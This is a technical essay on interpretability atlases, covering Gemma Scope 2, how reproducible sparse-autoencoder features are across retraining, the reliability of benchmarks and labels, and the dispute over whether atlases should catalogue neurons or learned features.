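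The two measures of reconstruction can diverge. Unexplained variance was roughly similar at all three sites, but prediction error rose more with residual-stream dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues had seen the same pattern and suggested that it occurs because all information from earlier layers passes through the residual stream, so even a small error there can greatly affect predictions. A single attention or MLP output, they reasoned, is only a small part of the total.

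McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for a dictionary's quality. The 2024 paper contains nearly the same sentence. A standard could still require developers to report several measures on the same text, so that readers could at least see where the results differ.

Even then, small differences in procedure matter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several public releases and notes that both Gemma Scopes exclude special tokens. Qwen-Scope, a release for Alibaba's models, instead filters out unusually large activations but doesn't specify the threshold, so the researchers had to try cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. Because these scores use squared distances, an activation 100 times larger than the rest can count 10,000 times as much, and a few tokens with such activations can change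 the result.

The choice of test text also matters, because a developer that tests only on text similar to the training data can miss weaknesses. Unless they noted otherwise, McDougall and colleagues evaluated on the same kind of text used to train the base dictionaries. In 2024, the team also tried other collections, and the dictionaries did worst on multilingual European Parliament proceedings, possibly because the training text was mostly English.

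A smaller problem is that Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4B chat model appears to contain copying errors. It describes the model's residual-stream dictionaries as trained on the 270M base model, and it lists a folder of cross-layer transcoders, which exist only for the two smallest models. Its sample code loads a dictionary for layer 12 from a folder that covers layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. An experienced user would spot these errors, but software that compared atlases automatically might miss them, so a standard should require each file to carry a machine-readable record of its model, layer and site.

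### What outsiders have done with it

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic, its fellows programme, MIT and the research centre Constellation, used the release to study whether a model can notice interference with its own activations. The researchers added a direction for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Across 500 concepts, it reported one in roughly 39% of trials, and it never did so when the researchers had injected nothing.

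The researchers used the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders to look for the cause. Some features in later layers, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "No" by default. An injected concept activates many features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the top-ranked gates to their usual strengths during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The most important gate is feature 9959 in layer 45. Because the transcoders are public, anyone who doubts the result can look up that feature and repeat the test.

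The explanation depends on the dictionary. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) notes that it relies on an external set of transcoders, an AI judge to score the answers and a cut-off for which features to include. The intervention is good evidence that the gates matter in Gemma, but weaker evidence that they are the natural units for describing the mechanism, since a different dictionary might divide it differently.

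Karne's work on labels benefited from the breadth of the release. Serbian has two alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without loss, so he could change the script of a sentence while keeping every word. In layer 53 of the 27B model, the features he tested missed 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic. He also found higher miss rates for Cyrillic in the 1B and 12B models, which would have been much harder to check if Google had mapped only one size.

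*What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) traced how models handle the memory of an AI agent, first in Alibaba's Qwen-3 and then in Gemma 3. In the 1B Gemma model, the features it identified for writing and reading memories had little causal effect (scores of 0.06 and 0.05), and activity was spread over many layers. In the 4B model, the scores rose to 0.29 and 0.33, and a hub appeared near the end of the network. The abilities became detectable in the same order as in Qwen-3.

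### How much Gemma tells us about Gemini

Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma, and no outsider can use it to inspect Gemini, Google's flagship family. The similar names are easy to confuse. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) mistakenly describes the release as a set of tools for interpreting "Gemini 3 models".

One reason to expect some resemblance is that Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes the open models as "built from the same technology that powers our Gemini models". Another is that findings have carried over between less closely related models. Researchers first observed detection of injected thoughts in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which noticed and correctly named about 20% of the concepts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggested only that some kind of anomaly detector might be responsible. Researchers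 then tested that idea on Gemma, and their findings provide a specific hypothesis about Claude that Anthropic could check.

One reason for caution about open stand-ins is their size. Someone who studied agent memory only in the 1B Gemma model would have concluded that there was no hub. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, makes a similar point about planning. If mechanisms appear between 1 and 4 billion parameters, more may well appear above 27 billion, and researchers could not find those by studying an open stand-in.

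Training after the base stage may matter as much. The introspection researchers also examined OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. Neither the base model nor the version trained to imitate good answers could tell injections from normal trials. The ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Two models could therefore share a design and most of their training text and still differ in a mechanism like this because their later training differed. Google's statement about shared technology does not establish how similar Gemma and Gemini are in this respect.

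How well a finding transfers from Gemma to Gemini therefore depends on its type. Weaknesses in the method probably transfer best. For example, if labels written from mostly English examples overstate what Gemma's features cover, using the same labelling process on Gemini should carry the same risk. Finding a mechanism in Gemma is a good reason to look for it in Gemini. Feature numbers and exact rates do not transfer, and failing to find something dangerous in Gemma is poor evidence that Gemini lacks it.

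A public atlas also influences which models people study. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chat models' personas, reports choosing Gemma 3 4B partly because it was one of the most modern models with official dictionaries. That choice is sensible, but it means that knowledge accumulates about whichever models developers decide to map. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, so a comparable map of a later model family is not guaranteed.

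Google could repeat a set of published Gemma experiments on Gemini, with the tests fixed in advance, and report which results held. This would give outsiders some evidence of how well Gemma stands in for Gemini without requiring Google to release any of Gemini's weights or dictionaries, though they would have to trust the report or send someone to check it.

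## Retraining experiments: do two maps of one model agree?

Anyone who downloads the same dictionary can look up a feature by its number, such as 9959 for the most important gate in the study of Gemma's introspection. But if Google retrained that dictionary from a different seed (random starting point), the new one might contain nothing like feature 9959. Several groups have retrained dictionaries for open-weight models to see how often features reappear.

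### Matching two dictionaries

Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, researchers match features by direction, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two at right angles. Take the toy dictionary from earlier, with d1 = (0.6, 0.8) for bridges and d2 = (1, 0) for San Francisco, and suppose a second run learns e1 = (0.8, 0.6) and e2 = (0.28, 0.96). The similarities are:

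| | e1 | e2 |
|---|---|---|
| d1 (bridges) | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| d2 (San Francisco) | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Both old features are closest to e1, but a one-to-one matching can use e1 only once. Pairing d1 with e2 and d2 with e1 is better because it gives a total of 1.74, while pairing d1 with e1 and d2 with e2 gives 1.24. For large dictionaries, a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the matching with the best total without trying every combination.

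The last step is to count the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. This threshold is strict enough in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by rotating one dictionary at random, which destroys any real correspondence, and found that no pair reached 0.7. In the unrotated dictionaries, matched features also tended to fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

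### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. They matched the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7. The shared portion was 30% in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in one of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small research model. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

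At 30%, roughly 39,000 of the Llama features have a counterpart in the rerun and 92,000 do not. Suppose a developer published an atlas like this and a regulator hired a second team to retrain the dictionary. The 92,000 unmatched entries would make cheating hard to detect, though they would not be evidence of it. If the developer had deleted a few hundred entries about deception, the team could not tell those gaps from those caused by a change of seed.

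Readers also can't identify the unmatched features by their labels. One unmatched Pythia feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a prediction test. Its assigned partner in the other run responds to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

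The share of features that recur depends heavily on how the developer trains the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more features active at once, and more overlap after longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With one common design, 2% of the features matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference's much earlier than the features did. A standard that required only good reconstruction would accept dictionaries whose entries were still changing.

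Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, have the most detailed results. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. By this measure 52% were stable and 10% unstable, with relatively few near the middle. They also compared training methods:

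| Method | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK (keeps the k strongest) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The first method, which is older, gives the most repeatable catalogue but the least accurate reconstruction. OpenAI used TopK for GPT-4 and Google used JumpReLU for Gemma, so both developers chose more accurate but less repeatable methods. With TopK, about 8% of features were still unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens.

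### What the unstable features are

The unstable features in GPT-2 had less effect on the model. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, and when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate, this still damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones did. Labels for unstable features more often described spelling or punctuation, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features. But a feature with a low average effect could still matter for safety, since a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour would also seldom fire.

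Individual unstable features rarely came back after retraining, but the region of activation space that they covered together did, so they were not simply noise. This can happen because different sets of features can describe the same region, just as two people can describe every point on a flat sheet of paper using different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane. Retraining recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while the features learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This mechanism could explain the instability in GPT-2, though the experiment doesn't prove that it accounts for every unstable feature.

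In another test, the group trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many features still received labels with high prediction scores, but few of those features recurred across dictionaries trained with different seeds. A reader who saw only the label scores could not have told that the model was untrained.

Retraining is expensive for a large model, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would recur. They used six measurements, such as how often a feature fires and how close it lies to its neighbours. Given a feature that recurred and one that did not, their method ranked the recurring one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. To their surprise, features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to recur than isolated ones. The method also worked on larger Pythia models and, after some rescaling,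 on GPT-2. But the largest model they tried has 410 million parameters, so a frontier developer would have to test the method again before relying on it.

In the same experiments, stability fell sharply at an extreme setting. On Pythia 70M, about 64% of features were stable when 64 were active at once, but only 3% were stable when 256 were active. Having 256 active features is extreme for this model because each of its activations has only 512 numbers.

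A model's most important features may not recur when its dictionary is retrained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In five of the ten models tested, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause is a single direction that accounts for more than 90% of the variation in those models' activations. A dictionary can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and each run learns a different one. If a standard required developers to publish their top-ranked features to limit selective disclosure, it could collect the least repeatable part of the dictionary. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features in affected models recurred.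 Across whole dictionaries, the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%.

### Are there canonical units to find?

All of these experiments retrain a dictionary at a fixed size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked what happens when the size changes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They have in mind something like the chemical elements. If features were canonical, a large enough dictionary would list them all, and a still larger one would add no new ones.

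Their first experiment, called stitching, tests whether a dictionary is complete. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a feature reduced the reconstruction error, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it increased the error, the smaller dictionary already contained that information and inserting the feature duplicated it. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to carry new information, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which the dictionary of 768 did not.

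Publishing the largest dictionary may not solve the problem, because the second experiment suggests that its features aren't atomic. Imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with just one. Training penalises having many active features, so it favours the nine combinations even though the model has only six concepts.

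To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It approximated each of the 49,152 features using about four of its 2,304 units. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a feature's units, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so it may miss much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

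Choosing a dictionary size is thus like choosing the scale of a map. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task, which is reasonable for a researcher but awkward for a standard. If one company published 16,000 features per layer and another published a million, a regulator could not tell from the counts which model had more concepts related to deception. Requiring the same size wouldn't fully solve this, because a larger model may need a larger dictionary for the same level of detail.

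### The case that consistency can be raised

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that many dictionaries are inconsistent but argue that researchers have given up too early. They want every dictionary to come with a consistency score, and propose the average similarity over the best one-to-one matching:

consistency = (1/m) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here m is the number of features, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two directions in pair i. The score reached about 0.80 with TopK training on Pythia 160M and settings chosen to maximize consistency.

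This 0.80 is an average similarity, while the 30% from Llama is a share of features, so the two can't be compared directly. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, in which case all the features pass the 0.7 threshold, or that 60% of pairs have a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.53, in which case only 60% pass. The Pythia model is also much smaller than Llama 3 8B, and its dictionary had an eighth as many features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average similarity, the share of features above 0.7, and the stricter count that Paulo and Belrose used, and a standard could require all three.

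Song and colleagues also argue mathematically that only one dictionary is possible, apart from the order and scale of its features, if exactly k features are active each time, the reconstruction is perfect, no two combinations of k features produce the same activation, and there is enough varied data. Real training only approximates these conditions. In tests on artificial data, dictionaries with the right number of features recovered the true ones with an average similarity of 0.97. When the dictionary had 160 features to represent 80 real ones, each run still matched the true features well (0.95), but the runs agreed less with each other (0.77) because several learned features could stand for the same real one. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a developer can't simply choose the right size.

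Two findings from Song and colleagues matter for an atlas regardless of the overall score. Common features were far more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest. Similar directions also usually had similar labels. An AI judge rated the labels of the closest pairs 8.3 out of 10 for similarity of meaning, and those of the most distant pairs 1.7. Song and colleagues add that consistency gives outsiders more reason to trust a dictionary trained on data they can't see, as with a closed model. To give outsiders that reason, someone other than the developer would have to run the comparison, or at least check it.

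Researchers disagree about which training method is best. TopK did best in Song and colleagues' experiments, but it was less stable than the older ReLU method in Paulo and Belrose's work and in the GPT-2 experiments. Part of the reason may be that Song and colleagues averaged over every pair, and their ReLU dictionaries contained many features that hardly ever fired. Better training can probably help in either case. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tied each feature's encoder direction, which is used to detect the feature, to its decoder direction, which is used to rebuild it. This improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead features on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, and agreement between seeds was also better on Gemma.

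### Can quality scores fill the gap?

A dictionary could still be worth publishing if its entries were accurate, even if another run would have produced different ones, but that depends on being able to measure accuracy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of these benchmarks. He ran the tests repeatedly on the same dictionary, tracked their scores during training, and checked some of them on artificial data whose real features he knew.

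Two of the tests failed. One checks whether removing certain features rids a classifier of a bias, such as the assumption that all doctors are men. The other checks whether removing the features for one category affects other categories. At some settings, both gave worse scores the longer a dictionary trained. The remaining tests were better but could seldom distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably told the variants apart. Four of those 7 measured plain reconstruction. A published score could therefore identify a very poor atlas, but a small difference between two companies' scores would mean little.

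The usual label test was fairly steady from one run to the next, but Chanin couldn't check it against the truth because his artificial features had no meaning in ordinary language. The test also omits a basic check of whether a feature fires on all the text its label describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model passages on which a feature had fired, had it write similar ones, and counted how often the feature fired on those. They used a million-feature dictionary from the first Gemma Scope. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

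That is only about 6% of the well-labelled features, but the researchers had already excluded most of their sample, including rare features and those that stopped firing when they shortened the original passages. Blind raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for genuine ones. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider dictionaries. If someone used a "harmful requests" feature as an alarm, they could not tell from a good label score how many harmful requests the feature missed.

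One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature sometimes fires in place of a more general one. A feature for words starting with S may stop firing on short words because another feature fires on them instead. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, reduced absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis, which breaks up words that usually occur together. On Gemma 2 2B, their score for freedom from absorption rose from 90.8 to 94.6 at the sparsest setting but fell slightly at two of the four settings.

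An atlas can also contain hidden overlap, with two entries for nearly the same direction. Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of dictionaries in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that the features contributing most to the activations were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. An average over all features hides this because it weights rarely active features the same as constantly active ones. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently firing features supplied 7.8% of the total activation on each input, and in some they supplied over 30%. Lim and colleagues found few near-duplicates in their small Pythia dictionaries, so the problem isn't universal. A developer could easily report how much overlap its dictionary contains.

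### New versions and other models

Developers update their models often, so an atlas would be more useful if its entries still applied after an update. When Google used base-model dictionaries on Gemma 2's chat version, prediction error rose slightly. The small rise suggests that the old directions were still useful together, but not that each one kept its meaning.

Google started each dictionary for the Gemma 3 chat models from the base model's dictionary. This kept the feature numbering, but it makes agreement between the two weaker evidence that a feature is real. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, and they suspect that this partly explains why other researchers matched features between neighbouring layers so successfully. Brzozowski and Chung similarly attribute the reported stability of a method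 called Archetypal SAEs to a shared starting point. The extra seeds released with Gemma Scope 2 are therefore a better test of its features than the matching numbers in its base and chat dictionaries. A developer that carries numbers over could publish the similarity between each old direction and its successor to show readers which features had moved.

Comparing different models is harder because their activations usually differ in length. Each activation has 512 numbers in Pythia 70M and 1,024 in Pythia 410M, so researchers can't measure the angle between a feature in one and a feature in the other. They can instead run the same text through both models and look for features that fire on the same passages. According to Ghosh and colleagues, earlier work by Lan and others found that the spaces features span are similar even in different language models. But as the GPT-2 experiments showed,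 two dictionaries can cover the same space and still divide it into different features.

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) instead maps new models onto one labelled concept space. The simplest such mapping is a table of weights M, fitted on shared text so that M·x, where x is the new model's activation, is as close as possible to the reference model's activation for the same passage. Every model could then use the same labels and identifiers, so developers would not have to label each dictionary from scratch. But the labels can only describe concepts in the reference space. If a new frontier model had a concept that the reference lacked, the mapping would either miss it or assign it to the nearest existing label, and new concepts may be the ones that safety researchers most want to see. The reference dictionary would also have its own unstable features, which would carry over to every model mapped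 onto it.

### What could have a stable identifier today

| Part of an atlas | Stable identifier today? | What the record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Layer or site in a model | Yes | The exact model version |
| Neuron | Yes, because it is a fixed unit of the model | The model version, layer and neuron number |
| Feature in one published dictionary | Yes | A fingerprint of the file and the feature's number in it |
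| Feature across retrainings | Only if it recurs | The matching rule and the share of runs in which it appeared |
| Region covered by unstable features | Possibly | A method for naming regions, which researchers have yet to agree on |
| Label | No | The labelling model, its instructions and the date |
| Concept across different models | Not yet | A shared reference space and a measure of fit |

The first three rows need little more than careful record-keeping, and they are enough for a researcher to cite a feature and a critic to look it up. The words listed under "effect on output" could be reproducible too. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use the weights to calculate which words a feature promotes, without sample text or a labelling model. By their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of words,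 though the cut-off was partly a matter of judgement. Anyone outside the company would need the weights to repeat the calculation.

Certifying that a feature recurs takes more work. If a feature reappears in all n retrainings, we can be 95% confident that its true recurrence rate is at least 0.05^(1/n). This lower bound is only 22% after two retrainings and 74% after ten. To establish a rate of at least 95% for a single feature, a developer would need 59 successes in a row. Fewer runs would probably be enough in practice, since most features in the GPT-2 experiments recurred either almost always or almost never. Gerasimov and colleagues also combined the features that recurred most often into a new dictionary. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. A developer could give permanent identifiers to a core set of such features and publish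 the rest with identifiers that apply only to that release.

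## Goodfire's neuron atlas and the dispute over what to map

A neuron is a fixed part of a model, so it is still there, with the same number, when researchers repeat their analysis. Most interpretability researchers nevertheless stopped cataloguing neurons and turned to learned features. In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this change was based on a mistake, and they put a neuron atlas online. If they are right, a standard should start from neurons rather than the learned features that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mapped.

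### Why researchers left neurons

The first problem was polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that seem unrelated. The most famous one, in the image model InceptionV1, fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project he started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

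Superposition became the leading explanation. Suppose a model has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts: cats, tax law and volcanoes. It could use (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for tax law and (0.7, 0.7) for volcanoes. The first neuron fires for cats and volcanoes, and the second fires for tax law and volcanoes. A passage about cats and tax law together would look much like one about volcanoes, but such passages are rare, so the model loses little. If models work this way, a list of single neurons would mislead readers, so researchers turned to SAEs to recover the combinations.

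Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. A model with two neurons and only two concepts could represent the concepts as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own neuron.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives two more reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. Representations appeared to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers, and recalling a single fact appeared to involve many neurons.

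### The argument that this was a misreading

Cammarata helped collect the early evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now writes that no later neuron reads that combination and he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

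He blames the messy neurons of InceptionV1 on its design and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should mix more unrelated concepts, but the small versions had broader neurons instead, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds.

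Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" and would seem unrelated to it without the middle step. Almost any two meanings can be linked by a chain of small steps, so this explanation would be hard to refute by looking at a finished model. Watching neurons change during training is a better test, and Cammarata reports that the pattern held everywhere he looked.

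In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. The estimates depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds mainly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so one auditor might count three jobs where another counts one.

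### What the tests on Qwen measured

The companion paper has firmer numbers. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts, and a shared expert processes every token. A neuron in such a model computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a·w to the residual stream. Here x is the input to the MLP, g, u and w are learned lists of numbers, and SiLU is a function that stays near zero when its input is strongly negative. The first factor therefore works as a gate. The second can be positive or negative, which gives the neuron its two poles.

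To find out how many neurons matter for each prediction, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, rose by 2.9%. The neurons removed differ from token to token, so the model could not do without 92.2% of its neurons altogether. But someone explaining a particular prediction can ignore most of them with only a small increase in average error. That error may be concentrated in rare or difficult text, which the average would not show, and GPT-4's dictionary showed that a seemingly small increase in loss can equal the gain from a great deal of training. The few neurons that remain may also be hard to understand.

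Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and they grouped each neuron's firings into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. A ranking by overall effect would put such a mode last, even if it mattered for safety.

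AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is fairly easy, because a judge can tell a passage about the Titanic from a recipe even if the description is vague. A passage about another shipwreck would be a harder test. The accuracy is also less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

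Another test used the descriptions to simulate neurons token by token. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and putting simulated activations in its place repairs some of the damage:

share recovered = damage repaired by the simulation / most damage that could be repaired

For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were repairable, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation repaired 5.84 units, or 58% of the total. The test is still stricter than the first one, because the simulation has to match how strongly the neuron activates as well as when. It leaves out weak activations, for which the descriptions are less precise.

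Finally, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something that drives the neuron, but it cannot rule out other causes. For example, an accurate description of the Colorado mode could pass this test without mentioning tornadoes.

Goodfire published its browsable neuron atlas with the paper, a day after Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a release of neurons from nine models. Because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is open-weight, a reader who doubts one of Goodfire's descriptions can run new text through the model and measure the neuron's activation directly. The reader would also need the dictionary to check an SAE feature this way.

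### What the sceptics found

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's figure of 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those without experts), by between 1.4 and 6.1 times. No person could read 286,000 entries to explain one token, though AI agents might summarize them. A neuron atlas would still be much shorter than a list of features. These figures imply that Gemma 3 27B has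 about 1.3 million neurons, while the standard dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 list about 104 million features for each version of that model.

inneratom-ai also questions how Goodfire counted. The team kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If the experimenter ranks all the neurons together, 12% is enough to stay within the same loss.

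A third criticism is that expert neurons may look unusually selective largely because the router sorts the tokens they receive. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the text beforehand. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

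These results weaken the claim that few neurons matter at once, but they do not show whether the neurons are understandable. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

The choice of text may matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original reasons for interpretability was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description that works on ordinary text could fail in those situations. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on closed models with unpublished designs, but considers it reasonable to expect some transfer.

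Older evidence against neurons is less persuasive. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata could accept this result, since he claims that newer designs have made neurons cleaner.

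Shone and Dunlap, who did their research in Anthropic's fellows programme, partly support him. They examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

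One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it adds the word "John", though it looks polysemantic to anyone reading the passages that activate it. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Because neurons need no extra training, these results would justify including them in an atlas even if features proved better for some tasks.

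### A shared address

The John neuron is number 2,760 in layer 28. Any team that studies the same copy of Llama 3.1 8B will find it there, so two teams can compare their descriptions neuron by neuron. Two teams with separately trained SAEs would first have to match their features, and many features would have no counterpart.

The address is fixed because the model applies its gate to each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons before that step would change the results. Some relabelling is still possible, because swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Reversing the signs of both u and w also leaves it unchanged, but exchanges the neuron's poles. A neuron's record should therefore include a fingerprint of the weight file, the layer, the expert (if there is one), the neuron's number and the sign of its activation.

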